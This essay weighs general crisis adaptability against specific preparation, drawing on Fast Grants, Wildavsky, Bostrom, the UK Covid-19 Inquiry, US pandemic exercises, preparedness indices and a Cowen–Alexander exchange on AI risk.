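# Adaptability and institution-building in crises: what COVID-era rapid grants teach about unforeseen risks

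## The argument for adaptability over prediction

Societies prepare for disasters in two ways. Specific preparation helps only if a particular predicted crisis occurs. For example, a stockpile of influenza drugs does little against anything except influenza. General capacity is the people, money, legal powers, infrastructure and knowledge that help in many different crises. Political scientists and economists have argued for decades about how to divide effort between the two, and the COVID-19 pandemic gave them much new evidence. In 2020 a small private programme called Fast Grants gave money to COVID-19 researchers within days, while most public funders took months. Some of its admirers concluded that, because nobody can tell which crisis will come next, a society should invest in adaptability, the ability to redirect people, money and organisations quickly once the nature of a crisis is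 clear. Adaptability depends on general capacity, but a country can have plenty of laboratories and still be unable to turn them to a new task within a week.

In *Patrick Collison — Why Silicon Valley's most talented should leave*, a podcast interview from February 2024, Dwarkesh Patel spoke with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe and co-founded Fast Grants. They were discussing AI, whose progress Collison called difficult to forecast, when Patel asked whether COVID-19 and Fast Grants had taught a "meta lesson" that "you obviously can't predict these things in advance" and that what matters most once a crisis has begun is having "competent individuals who can synthesize and organize information", along with new initiatives and institutions. Patel described these as coming "in addition to specific countermeasures". Collison broadly agreed, answering in one sentence that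 the "adaptability premium" would probably go "way up" over the next decade, but he did not define "premium".

Collison's advice on who should lead a crisis response complicates the lesson a little. Patel suggested that something like Fast Grants should exist when the need arises during the transition to advanced AI, and that Collison would be a good person to lead it. Collison declined the compliment, describing Fast Grants as "three beloved squirrels in a trench coat", meaning himself, his wife and the economist Tyler Cowen. He noted that Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, chose a domain expert, Moncef Slaoui, as its leader, and advised working out who the Slaoui of the next problem is and hiring that person. The right expert depends on the problem, so a government cannot make the appointment beforehand and can only keep the ability to make it quickly.

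Cowen had argued for similar priorities in November 2022, just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and brought down the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse). In a short Marginal Revolution post, *A simple point about existential risk*, he observed that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the threat to the fund itself, "even though they were as close to it as one could possibly be". He concluded that their forecasts about larger and more distant systems deserved little trust, and that he would rather "invest in talent and good institutions" than fine-tune predictions.

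The inference is weaker than it looks. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, a fraud is deliberately hidden, and the people who live on the money have reasons not to look for it. The Future Fund was also a new institution with able staff that made grants quickly, so its end counts against Patel's remedy about as much as it counts against forecasting.

Cowen had given Patel a fuller version of his view earlier that year, in *Tyler Cowen*, another episode of the podcast. He held that existential risk matters much more than almost anyone thinks, but that most good ways of limiting it are on a familiar list that includes economic growth and support for science. He complained of people with "super-specific hypotheses" about AI. Yet he favoured an asteroid protection programme, which prepares for one specific risk. This exception makes sense because astronomers can compute orbits many years ahead and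 engineers know in principle how to deflect an asteroid.

### Anticipation and resilience

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already tried to say when such exceptions hold. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but thought that learning to recover from error was usually the better strategy. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his definitions of the two strategies. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest".

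Wildavsky's main worry about anticipation was that it would waste resources. People can imagine many dangers, but only a few turn out to be real, and nobody can say beforehand which. Precautions against the others use up resources that a society would need when a real danger arrived. He compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed thousands, and attributed the difference to wealth. Building codes, which are a form of anticipation, must also explain some of it.

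James Short (1990) stated Wildavsky's rule exactly in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book. Resilience is preferable unless people can both predict a change well and know well what to do about it. When people had only one of these, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience, because precautions based on partial knowledge can do more harm than they prevent.

Short thought that Wildavsky had gone too far. He pointed out that governments monitor public health in anticipation of trouble, and that this monitoring helps explain why health has improved and why societies can respond to disease at all. Wildavsky relied on redundancy, which works only if the backups still work when one part fails. Short also worried that damage to the biosphere might be close to a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, where trial and error would be the wrong method.

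Wildavsky was less one-sided than his book's provocative style suggests. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated within a week of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) sought a balance between anticipation and resilience. Leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He proposed guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and meeting the rest as they came. He also wanted each generation to leave the next an "enhanced general capability".

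Wildavsky, though, was arguing against regulators who forbid a technology until somebody proves it safe, and he trusted markets to supply the resilience. Patel was talking about bodies that people set up in the middle of an emergency, and Wildavsky's cases, which include chemical carcinogens, nuclear power and tort law, offer little evidence about those. William Clark came closer to Patel's subject in a 1981 International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis report on the history of risk management. He wrote that societies' ability to cope with the unknown depends on "the flexibility of their institutions and individuals" and on freedom to experiment with different ways of adapting.

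### Four claims that can fail separately

Patel's lesson bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

The argument for adaptability rests on the claim that prediction of specific crises fails. Forecasters can miss the kind of crisis or its date, but specific preparation is pointless only when the kind is unknown. Fire brigades, for example, prepare for fires without knowing when they will happen. The economist Frank Knight, whom Short cites, distinguished risk, which people can calculate and insure against, from uncertainty, which they cannot. The claim is strongest under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot list all the possible outcomes or agree on their probabilities. It is weaker wherever somebody published a forecast that named the crisis and gave others enough information to act on.

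Few people would deny that capable individuals matter, but judging how much they mattered in a particular case requires asking what would have happened without the programme or decision. If another competent person would have made the same choice a week later, the individual saved a week, which may matter a great deal in a fast epidemic.

Money appears in Patel's example but not in his sentence. A rapid grant is research money that a funder awards within days or weeks of application, whereas a standard grant takes many months. Part of the usual delay comes from peer review, the assessment of a proposal or paper by other researchers in the field, so a funder that wants speed may have to accept less scrutiny. It can do this by regranting, which means giving a budget to chosen individuals, who may award grants from it on their own judgement. Fast money matters when funding is the bottleneck,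 the slowest step, which sets the speed of the whole process. A laboratory waiting for patient samples or a safety licence gains nothing from a grant that arrives in two days.

The claim that new institutions matter needs support from cases in which a new body did something that existing ones could not or would not do in time. Otherwise, an old institution with new orders might have done the same. A new fund that pays scientists in university laboratories also relies on decades of work by older bodies, which trained the scientists and bought the equipment, so the fund should not get all the credit for the results.

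What a government should prepare depends on which of these claims it accepts. A list of capable people costs almost nothing to keep, but a rapid grant scheme needs a reserve of money and the legal authority to spend it without the usual reviews.

### A worked example

The numbers below are an illustration and estimate nothing real. Suppose that ten crises are possible, each with a 2% chance of occurring in some period. Each would cause the same loss, which counts as 1, and each kind of preparation costs the same. Specific preparation averts 80% of the loss from the one crisis it addresses. General capacity averts 30% of the loss from any of the ten. The expected benefit is the chance of a crisis multiplied by the share of the loss averted:

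- Specific preparation: 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016
- General capacity: 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06

The 0.20 is the expected number of crises, which is the sum of the ten probabilities. General capacity comes out almost four times as valuable because it applies to all of the crises, even though it is a much weaker remedy in any single one.

If the total stays at 20 percentage points but one crisis accounts for 15 of them, specific preparation for that crisis is worth 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. General capacity is still worth 0.06, half as much. The two are equal when the leading crisis has a 7.5% chance (0.06 ÷ 0.8), which is three-eighths of the total. A forecaster therefore does not have to be very good to make specific preparation the better choice. They only have to identify a crisis that accounts for more than three-eighths of the total, and they don't need to know when it will happen.

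The example favors forecasting in one respect, because it assumes that the list of possible crises is complete. If an eleventh crisis that nobody thought of also has a 2% chance, the figure for general capacity in the even case rises to 0.066, while the figure for specific preparation stays at 0.016. The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that general capacity averts 30% of losses. To match specific preparation, it needs to avert only 8% when the ten crises are equally likely, but 60% when one of them has a 15% chance.

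A real budget can pay for both specific plans and general capacity, so the order in which a government funds them matters. Suppose a government has already prepared for the main crisis in the case with 15 points on one crisis. If general capacity averts 30% of the remaining loss, it adds 0.024. A second specific plan, for one of the nine minor crises, adds less than 0.005. Wildavsky recommended roughly this balance in 1979, advising governments to prepare directly for the most likely danger and then stop listing others.

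### Harm that allows no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the main objection in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. Victims of an endurable disaster can recover or find ways of coping, while a terminal one annihilates them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, with an adverse outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

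Bostrom argued that people learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. With existential risks, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is unworkable. He wanted people to foresee new types of threat and act to prevent them, accepting the sacrifices involved before they had seen any harm. He was worried about irreversible harm, which is damage that allows no recovery or second attempt.

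This objection changes one number in the worked example, the 30% for general capacity. That number depends on people using the capacity to respond after a crisis has begun, so it drops to zero for a crisis whose harm is complete before anyone can respond.

| Assumption | Specific preparation for one crisis | General capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten crises at 2%, all reversible | 0.016 | 0.060 |
| Ten crises at 2%, the prepared-for one irreversible | 0.016 | 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054 |
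| One crisis at 15%, all reversible | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| One crisis at 15%, that one irreversible | 0.12 | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 |

With even chances and equal losses, a single irreversible crisis hardly matters. But Bostrom would reject the assumption of equal losses, since he counts the future generations who would never live. If the irreversible loss is *k* times as large as the others, specific preparation against it is worth 0.016 × *k*, which exceeds 0.054 when *k* is above about 3.4. Human extinction is surely more than 3.4 times as bad as an ordinary global disaster.

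A defender of adaptability can dispute the claim that it has zero value against irreversible catastrophes. General capacities such as good basic science and competent inspectors may prevent a catastrophe that nobody had specifically planned for. Many crises also build up gradually, so a society that reacts within days can still act between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return. That interval varies by danger, and adaptability has zero value only where the interval is too short to use.

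The 80% is also open to doubt. Wildavsky noted that people anticipate dangers either from experience or from theory, and "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left." A government can rehearse for influenza because influenza keeps coming back. Extinction is irreversible, so reacting to it afterward is useless, but there is also no earlier case to check plans against, which makes preparation harder to get right. Bostrom's own list of ways the world might end includes "something unforeseen," which no specific plan can cover.

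Wildavsky and Cowen both accepted that some harm is irreversible. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Cowen told Patel that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone but might set civilisation back more or less permanently, and that there was no reason to assume it would "just bounce back". So they share Bostrom's premise, at least for some dangers. They disagree with him about how well anyone can identify those dangers in advance and whether the specific measures proposed would work.

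COVID-19 killed millions of people but was, in Bostrom's terms, an endurable disaster for humanity. Evidence from it can help show how large the 30% is in similar crises, but it is much weaker evidence about crises after which nobody can try again.

### Cowen and Alexander on AI

The dispute sharpened in March 2023, when Cowen applied his distrust of prediction to AI. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) claims that most living Americans have known only relative safety and no truly radical technological change, and that AI will end that. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring, which in his telling included the scientific revolution, the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps the religious wars of the seventeenth century. In his view, people can predict the short-term effects of such a technology, imperfectly, but are no good at predicting the medium or long term.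 He wrote that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" and considered every specific scenario rather unlikely.

Cowen suggested that careful thinkers might still talk themselves into fear because a story of destruction is shorter and easier to tell than one in which society holds together. Destroying is easier than creating, and a story of society holding together needs many parts that nobody can describe in advance. He thought people therefore become gloomier the longer they argue about an open future. He called extinction through AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

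Cowen also raised an objection to his own argument, asking who would board a plane under radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground was not an option, because the old stability was ending with or without AI and there was no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. He therefore preferred to go ahead and get the benefits, including help with other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He still supported work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

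Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea how something could go, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would conclude that the ship was safe just because nobody could predict what it would do.

Alexander then considered three stronger versions of Cowen's argument and rejected them all. The first was that new technologies have a low base rate of killing everyone. Alexander objected that counting the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor gives a base rate near 100%, and that Cowen had not argued for one comparison over the other. The second was that extinction is just one of a hundred scenarios and so has a 1% chance. That works only if the scenarios are equally likely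 and equally detailed, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more of them. The third was that a danger has zero probability until somebody proves it. In response, Alexander recalled early 2020, when doctors took a lack of studies on human-to-human transmission of the coronavirus as a reason to relax. He estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction and asked what number Cowen meant by "distant".

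These replies succeed against what Cowen wrote about probability. Alexander's own claim that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50% is weaker, because that figure comes from dividing the future into two outcomes, extinction and everything else, and he had just shown that such divisions are arbitrary. His 33% estimate has to rest on arguments about AI, which the post does not give.

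Cowen can answer that he never argued that AI is safe because its risks are uncertain. His case for going ahead rests on the claim that stasis is no longer an option, which Alexander did not address. This is the better part of the essay, but it proves less than Cowen wanted, because the end of stasis does not settle how fast to go or which precautions to take. His agnosticism was also selective, since he expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad "considerably", which is itself a medium-term forecast about a radical technology. In the podcast episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (EconTalk, May 2023), he put the burden of proof on people worried about AI, who in his view had yet to make a convincing case and were too willing to empower the state over a risk "far from certain". Alexander's point about the coronavirus applies here too, because a government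 that waits for certainty is also making a choice.

The table above covers much of the disagreement between Cowen and Alexander. Cowen divides the danger among many possible futures, each with a small share, which favours general capacity. Alexander puts a third on a single irreversible future, a more extreme version of the bottom row. But Cowen made another argument in the 2022 interview that bears on the 80% figure. He told Patel that the ability of worried people to limit AI risk "might basically be zero", because the sloppiest developers would cause the disaster and they would not be taking classes on alignment. If he was right, the value of specific preparation falls from 0.12 to zero, below even the 0.015 for general capacity. He would then need to explain why he was funding alignment research.

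## Pandemic plans and forecasts before 2020

From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, British officials described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, civil servants told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that a bad one might kill 750,000 people. A 3% annual chance comes to about one in four over a decade. Given these warnings, forecasting and specific preparation should have worked in Britain, if they work anywhere.

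*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of why they did not. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Officials planned around a "reasonable worst case" for each type of danger, with two for infectious disease. In the 2019 versions, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people and any other new infection killed 200. By June 2023, the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, over a thousand times the toll in the second scenario.

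The figure of 200 came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. An expert committee had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse, but the Department of Health used SARS as its only model. Officials repeatedly claimed to have a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it, received only interim plans from individual health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

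Several witnesses told her that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen from experience. She disagreed, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do. The World Health Organization had put both on its list of research priorities by 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. She was judging with hindsight, and she accepted that nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. But British planners only needed to add a scenario in which something other than influenza spread as widely as influenza, which they could have done without guessing the virus. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that compiled the risk assessments, said that it lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

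### Planning to cope with the deaths

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The Department of Health assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die, or up to 837,500 people in the 2020 population. It expected to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 of these deaths in the first 15 weeks. It did not expect to stop the virus and planned to encourage healthy people to live normally for as long as possible.

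Hancock told the Inquiry that this fatalism was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. The evidence mostly supports him, although he had a motive to blame a doctrine he had inherited, since he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before the pandemic. The planners' influenza scenario was deadlier than COVID-19 turned out to be with lockdowns and vaccines, but they had not considered trying to prevent such a disaster.

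In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) call for governments to plan without ranking risks by likelihood. They argue that the influenza preparations failed for a different reason: planners did not anticipate transmission by people without symptoms. This can't be the full explanation, because Hallett lists widespread asymptomatic infection as a feature of the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a good influenza plan would have had to deal with it too.

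The strategy was also supposed to be adaptable. Its supporters called it "ready for flu, ready for anything", but ministers abandoned it almost as soon as COVID-19 arrived. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to impose one. The plan was not flexible in practice because nobody had funded the capacity it would need. Public Health England, the agency responsible for disease control, had systems to test and trace a few hundred cases and had taken no steps to expand its laboratory capacity in an emergency.

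### What the British exercises found

The government had also rehearsed for a pandemic. Exercise Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, involved more than 950 people, including ministers at simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. According to Public Health England's *Annex B*, the official report on the exercise, it began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, with a vaccine ordered but not yet available. Participants therefore did not practise responding to the early weeks, when they might have tried to stop the spread.

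Even so, the organisers concluded that British plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organisations took part with plans missing, and others relied on staff memories of the mild 2009 influenza pandemic. Officials therefore knew more than three years before COVID-19 that the UK was not ready even for the pandemic it had predicted.

According to Hallett, a committee of ministers agreed in February 2017 to consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home, along with "more radical measures" to control transmission. Officials left both out of the work plan that followed. The board in charge of that work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, as staff moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were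 still incomplete. The work was already running late before staff moved, so Yellowhammer was not the only cause of the delay.

Yellowhammer also had benefits. The minister Oliver Dowden said it had made Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Other witnesses mentioned larger medicine stockpiles and a better understanding of supply chains. Dowden was defending his own government's decision, but this is still a fair example of general capacity.

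The exercise closest to the real event, Exercise Alice in February 2016, was much smaller. It simulated a MERS outbreak in England with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and the briefing paper and the comparison remained unfinished. The Local Government Association, whose members would have had to carry out much of the work, learned of the exercise in 2022.

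After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built isolation capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used both from January 2020, though it had not predicted COVID-19 any better than Britain had. Wildavsky's distinction between learning from experience and learning from theory fits this case well. Experience can also mislead, and Hallett thought the 2009 pandemic had given British governments a false sense of security.

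Her second report, in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. It cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. The figure depends on how much people would have changed their behaviour without an order, but it gives some idea of how much speed can matter. In the part of the report reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a local blog post, she accepted that no plan can be complete but argued that leaders react faster when they have considered more scenarios in advance. If she is right, planning is one way to become adaptable, though the experience of Alice suggests that this works only if somebody acts on the plan.

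Hallett's first report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry made ten recommendations, including a wider range of scenarios, a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to assess readiness. The inquiry lists responses from all four UK governments in January 2025 and further updates a year later.

### Crimson Contagion and Event 201

In 2019 the United States ran a larger rehearsal, a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. It ended with a four-day simulation in August, involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The scenario was an outbreak of a new H7N9 influenza virus, which according to HuffPost began in China and was expected to make 110 million Americans ill.

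The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes problems in the federal response to a simulated influenza pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. A pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the relevant law, so the main federal relief fund would probably be unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and would have to ask Congress for it. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or drugs, and other countries would be competing for the same imports. All of these problems applied to a coronavirus as well, so an exercise can show who lacks money or authority even if it simulates the wrong virus.

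HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration did little in response to the simulation. That is a little harsh, because the cover memo of the final report is dated 9 December 2019, only weeks before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of cases. But the simulation had ended in August, and HHS had designed it around weaknesses already visible in the responses to the 2009 pandemic, Ebola and Zika. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) noted that federal agencies had developed a range of response plans for biological incidents, and the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that experts had warned for decades of deficiencies in planning.

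Event 201 used a scenario closer to COVID-19. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held the exercise in New York on 18 October 2019, with participants from business, government and public health. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers published recommendations on cooperation between governments and companies in January 2020, when the COVID-19 outbreak was already under way, so nobody had time to act on them.

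Event 201's organisers said that it was a scenario and not a forecast, so its use of a coronavirus does not make it a successful prediction. The same Johns Hopkins centre had used an engineered parainfluenza virus in its 2018 exercise, and planners who rehearse many pathogens will sometimes pick the right family. The scenario also ruled out a vaccine in the first year, which proved too pessimistic.

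### Did readiness scores predict deaths?

In the same month as Event 201, the Johns Hopkins centre, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. They gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its international commitments, and its political and other risks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9, against an average of 40.2. New Zealand came 35th and went on to have one of the lowest COVID-19 death rates in the rich world.

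Early studies found that the scores were poor predictors. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey and colleagues (2020) ranked members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, and found that the ranking did not match the index. In some worldwide comparisons, countries with higher scores even reported more deaths.

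That pattern could appear even if preparedness saved lives, for two reasons. A country with few laboratories and poor death registration scores badly on the index and also misses many of its COVID-19 deaths. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and therefore to have older populations, and the risk of dying from the infection rises steeply with age.

Correcting for these problems has not settled the question. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) estimated actual infections and the share of infected people who died in 177 countries up to September 2021. Age structure explained about 47% of the variation in that share. After adjustment, preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either outcome, but countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

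Ledesma, Isaac, Dowell and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable result in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths, the number above normal, which includes deaths that no doctor attributed to the virus. They compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure, and controlled for income. Higher index scores were associated with lower mortality (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). But the association did not appear when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist. Some of the researchers had also helped to create the index. The early claim that preparedness made no difference was too strong, but the evidence that it helped depends on which estimate of excess deaths is used.

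One problem is that the index mostly measures what a country has, not whether its leaders will use it. Hallett thought the ranking might have reassured the British government. She wrote that if anyone had asked what the country was prepared for, the only answer would have been the 2011 strategy.

### Which predictions failed

Patel's claim that nobody can predict such crises is too broad, because people have predicted some aspects of them much better than others. Governments and scientists widely predicted that a pandemic would come, and the British estimated its annual probability. Nobody predicted that a particular coronavirus would emerge in late 2019, although Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness to the Inquiry, called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

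Predictions of how societies would respond were much worse. The organisers of Cygnus admitted relying on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about the public's reaction. George Osborne, a former chancellor, told the Inquiry that no Western treasury he knew of had planned for people staying at home for months. British national output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. Much of both the damage and the protection came from choices that the planners had not considered.

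British officials had identified their leading risk, and it was close to the right one. The worked example above also assumes that specific preparation averts 80% of losses. That assumption fit Britain less well, because the country had a specific plan but had not built most of what would have made it effective. Britain's failure is therefore poor evidence that forecasting is useless.

### Forecasting in 2026

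Forecasting has changed a good deal since then, mainly because of AI. The website Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. On a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

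These results show skill at questions that have recent data behind them and resolve within months, which gives forecasters plenty of feedback. Typical questions in the spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. As Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the scores also only compare forecasters with one another, so we can infer little from a high rank about how predictable the events were.

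Forecasters get almost no feedback on rare crises. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a pandemic at 3% and another at 1%. Ten years without a pandemic have a probability of 74% if the first is right and 90% if the second is, so they favour the second by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. Even a pandemic in the first year would favour the first forecaster by just 3 to 1. No forecasting contest lasting a few months can show which of them is right. Forecasters also can only answer questions that somebody has thought of, and in 2018 hardly anyone was asking whether Britain would order its population to stay at home.

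Forecasters may be more useful once an outbreak has begun. The questions are then much closer to the ones these contests test, such as whether cases will double in a week or whether a region's hospitals will fill up by the end of the month. Good answers in February 2020 could have given governments a reason to act sooner, provided they had the means ready.

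## How Fast Grants worked

As the first American lockdowns began in March 2020, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen asked leading scientists how they were paying for COVID-19 research. They wrote in the online magazine Future in 2021 that they were surprised to find some of the world's top virologists still waiting to hear whether they could spend existing grants on the new virus. They had expected the government to be making decisions within days. Research money is usually tied to a particular project, so even a well-funded laboratory could be unable to start work on COVID-19. John Bell, a scientist in Ottawa who develops viruses that attack cancer, wanted to turn them into a COVID-19 vaccine. *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* (Borthwick, 2022) quotes him as saying, "We couldn't use our funding for cancer research to do this."

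Collison and Cowen decided to start their own fund in a five-minute phone call, according to Stiffman (2023). The third founder was Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley. The founders modelled the fund on the National Defense Research Committee, which funded American weapons research in the Second World War. Its head, Vannevar Bush, recalled that it could review a project within a week and authorise it the next day.

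Fast Grants opened its first call for applications on 7 April 2020, according to the programme's page of rules, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*. The founders say this was about ten days after they had the idea. Cowen put it at about a week, starting with "zero dedicated funding", in Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). Donors had put together more than $10 million by the time the Mercatus Center announced the launch in *Mercatus' Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19*.

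### Applying for a grant

The founders designed the application form to take less than 30 minutes and promised an answer within 48 hours. Applicants could ask for $10,000 to $500,000. They had to be principal investigators (scientists who run their own laboratories or research programmes) at an academic institution in any country, and already working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months.

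These conditions handled much of the screening before review. A university had already hired each applicant, and each applicant had already judged the project worth their time. Fast Grants could decide quickly partly because it relied on universities' slower hiring decisions. The founders did not apply the rule strictly, though. Their list of recipients includes two nonprofits, the Center for Open Science and Addgene, which supplies laboratories with biological materials.

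Recipients had few duties. They had to send a monthly update for six months, which could be a single paragraph, and post a preprint of any paper when they submitted it to a journal. Fast Grants claimed no rights over inventions. Recipients could move the money to any other COVID-19 research without asking permission, and their universities could take at most 10% of the grant for overheads.

The earliest grants took longer than the 48 hours the founders later reported. Piper (2020), in *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours*, reported that reviewers held back the first decisions for five days to learn how strong a typical application was. Cowen announced the first 40 awards, worth about $7 million, on 16 April, more than a week after the launch. Borthwick reports that Jonathan Maguire, a paediatrician and one of the Canadian winners, applied on 6 April (a day before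 the official launch, so one of those two dates may be slightly off), heard on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. Two weeks was still very fast by the standards of public funders.

### Choosing among 6,000 applications

The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. They received about 4,000 within a week and stopped accepting more. Over the whole programme they received more than 6,000 applications and made more than 260 grants worth over $50 million. About 4% of applicants succeeded, and the average grant was about $190,000.

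Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read the applications under the direction of Silvana Konermann, a biochemistry professor at Stanford. The founders estimated that each reviewer spent 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours in total, which comes to 4 to 8 minutes per application. At least three reviewers looked at every application that won. They can't have given the rest the same attention, because reading all 6,000 three times would have left roughly one to three minutes per reading. Konermann told Piper that the process was "very much rigorous peer review, it was just accelerated", a description that hardly fits most of the rejected applications, though it may fit the winners.

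The reviewers did not have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. The panel made recommendations, and Cowen made the final decisions.

This rule favours unusual projects more than averaging scores does. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. A sound but predictable project gets 7, 7 and 7. An unusual one gets 10, 6 and 2, because one reviewer sees something in it that the others don't. The averages are 7 and 6, so a funder that ranks by average picks the predictable project, while a funder that looks for a 9 or 10 from any reviewer picks the unusual one.

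The drawback is that bad projects sometimes find a supporter too. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, 60% of reviewers would strongly support a good conventional project, 30% a good unusual one, and 10% a bad one. Three reviewers judge each proposal independently.

| Strong supporters needed | Good, conventional | Good, unusual | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 94% | 66% | 27% |
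| Two of three | 65% | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 3% | 0.1% |

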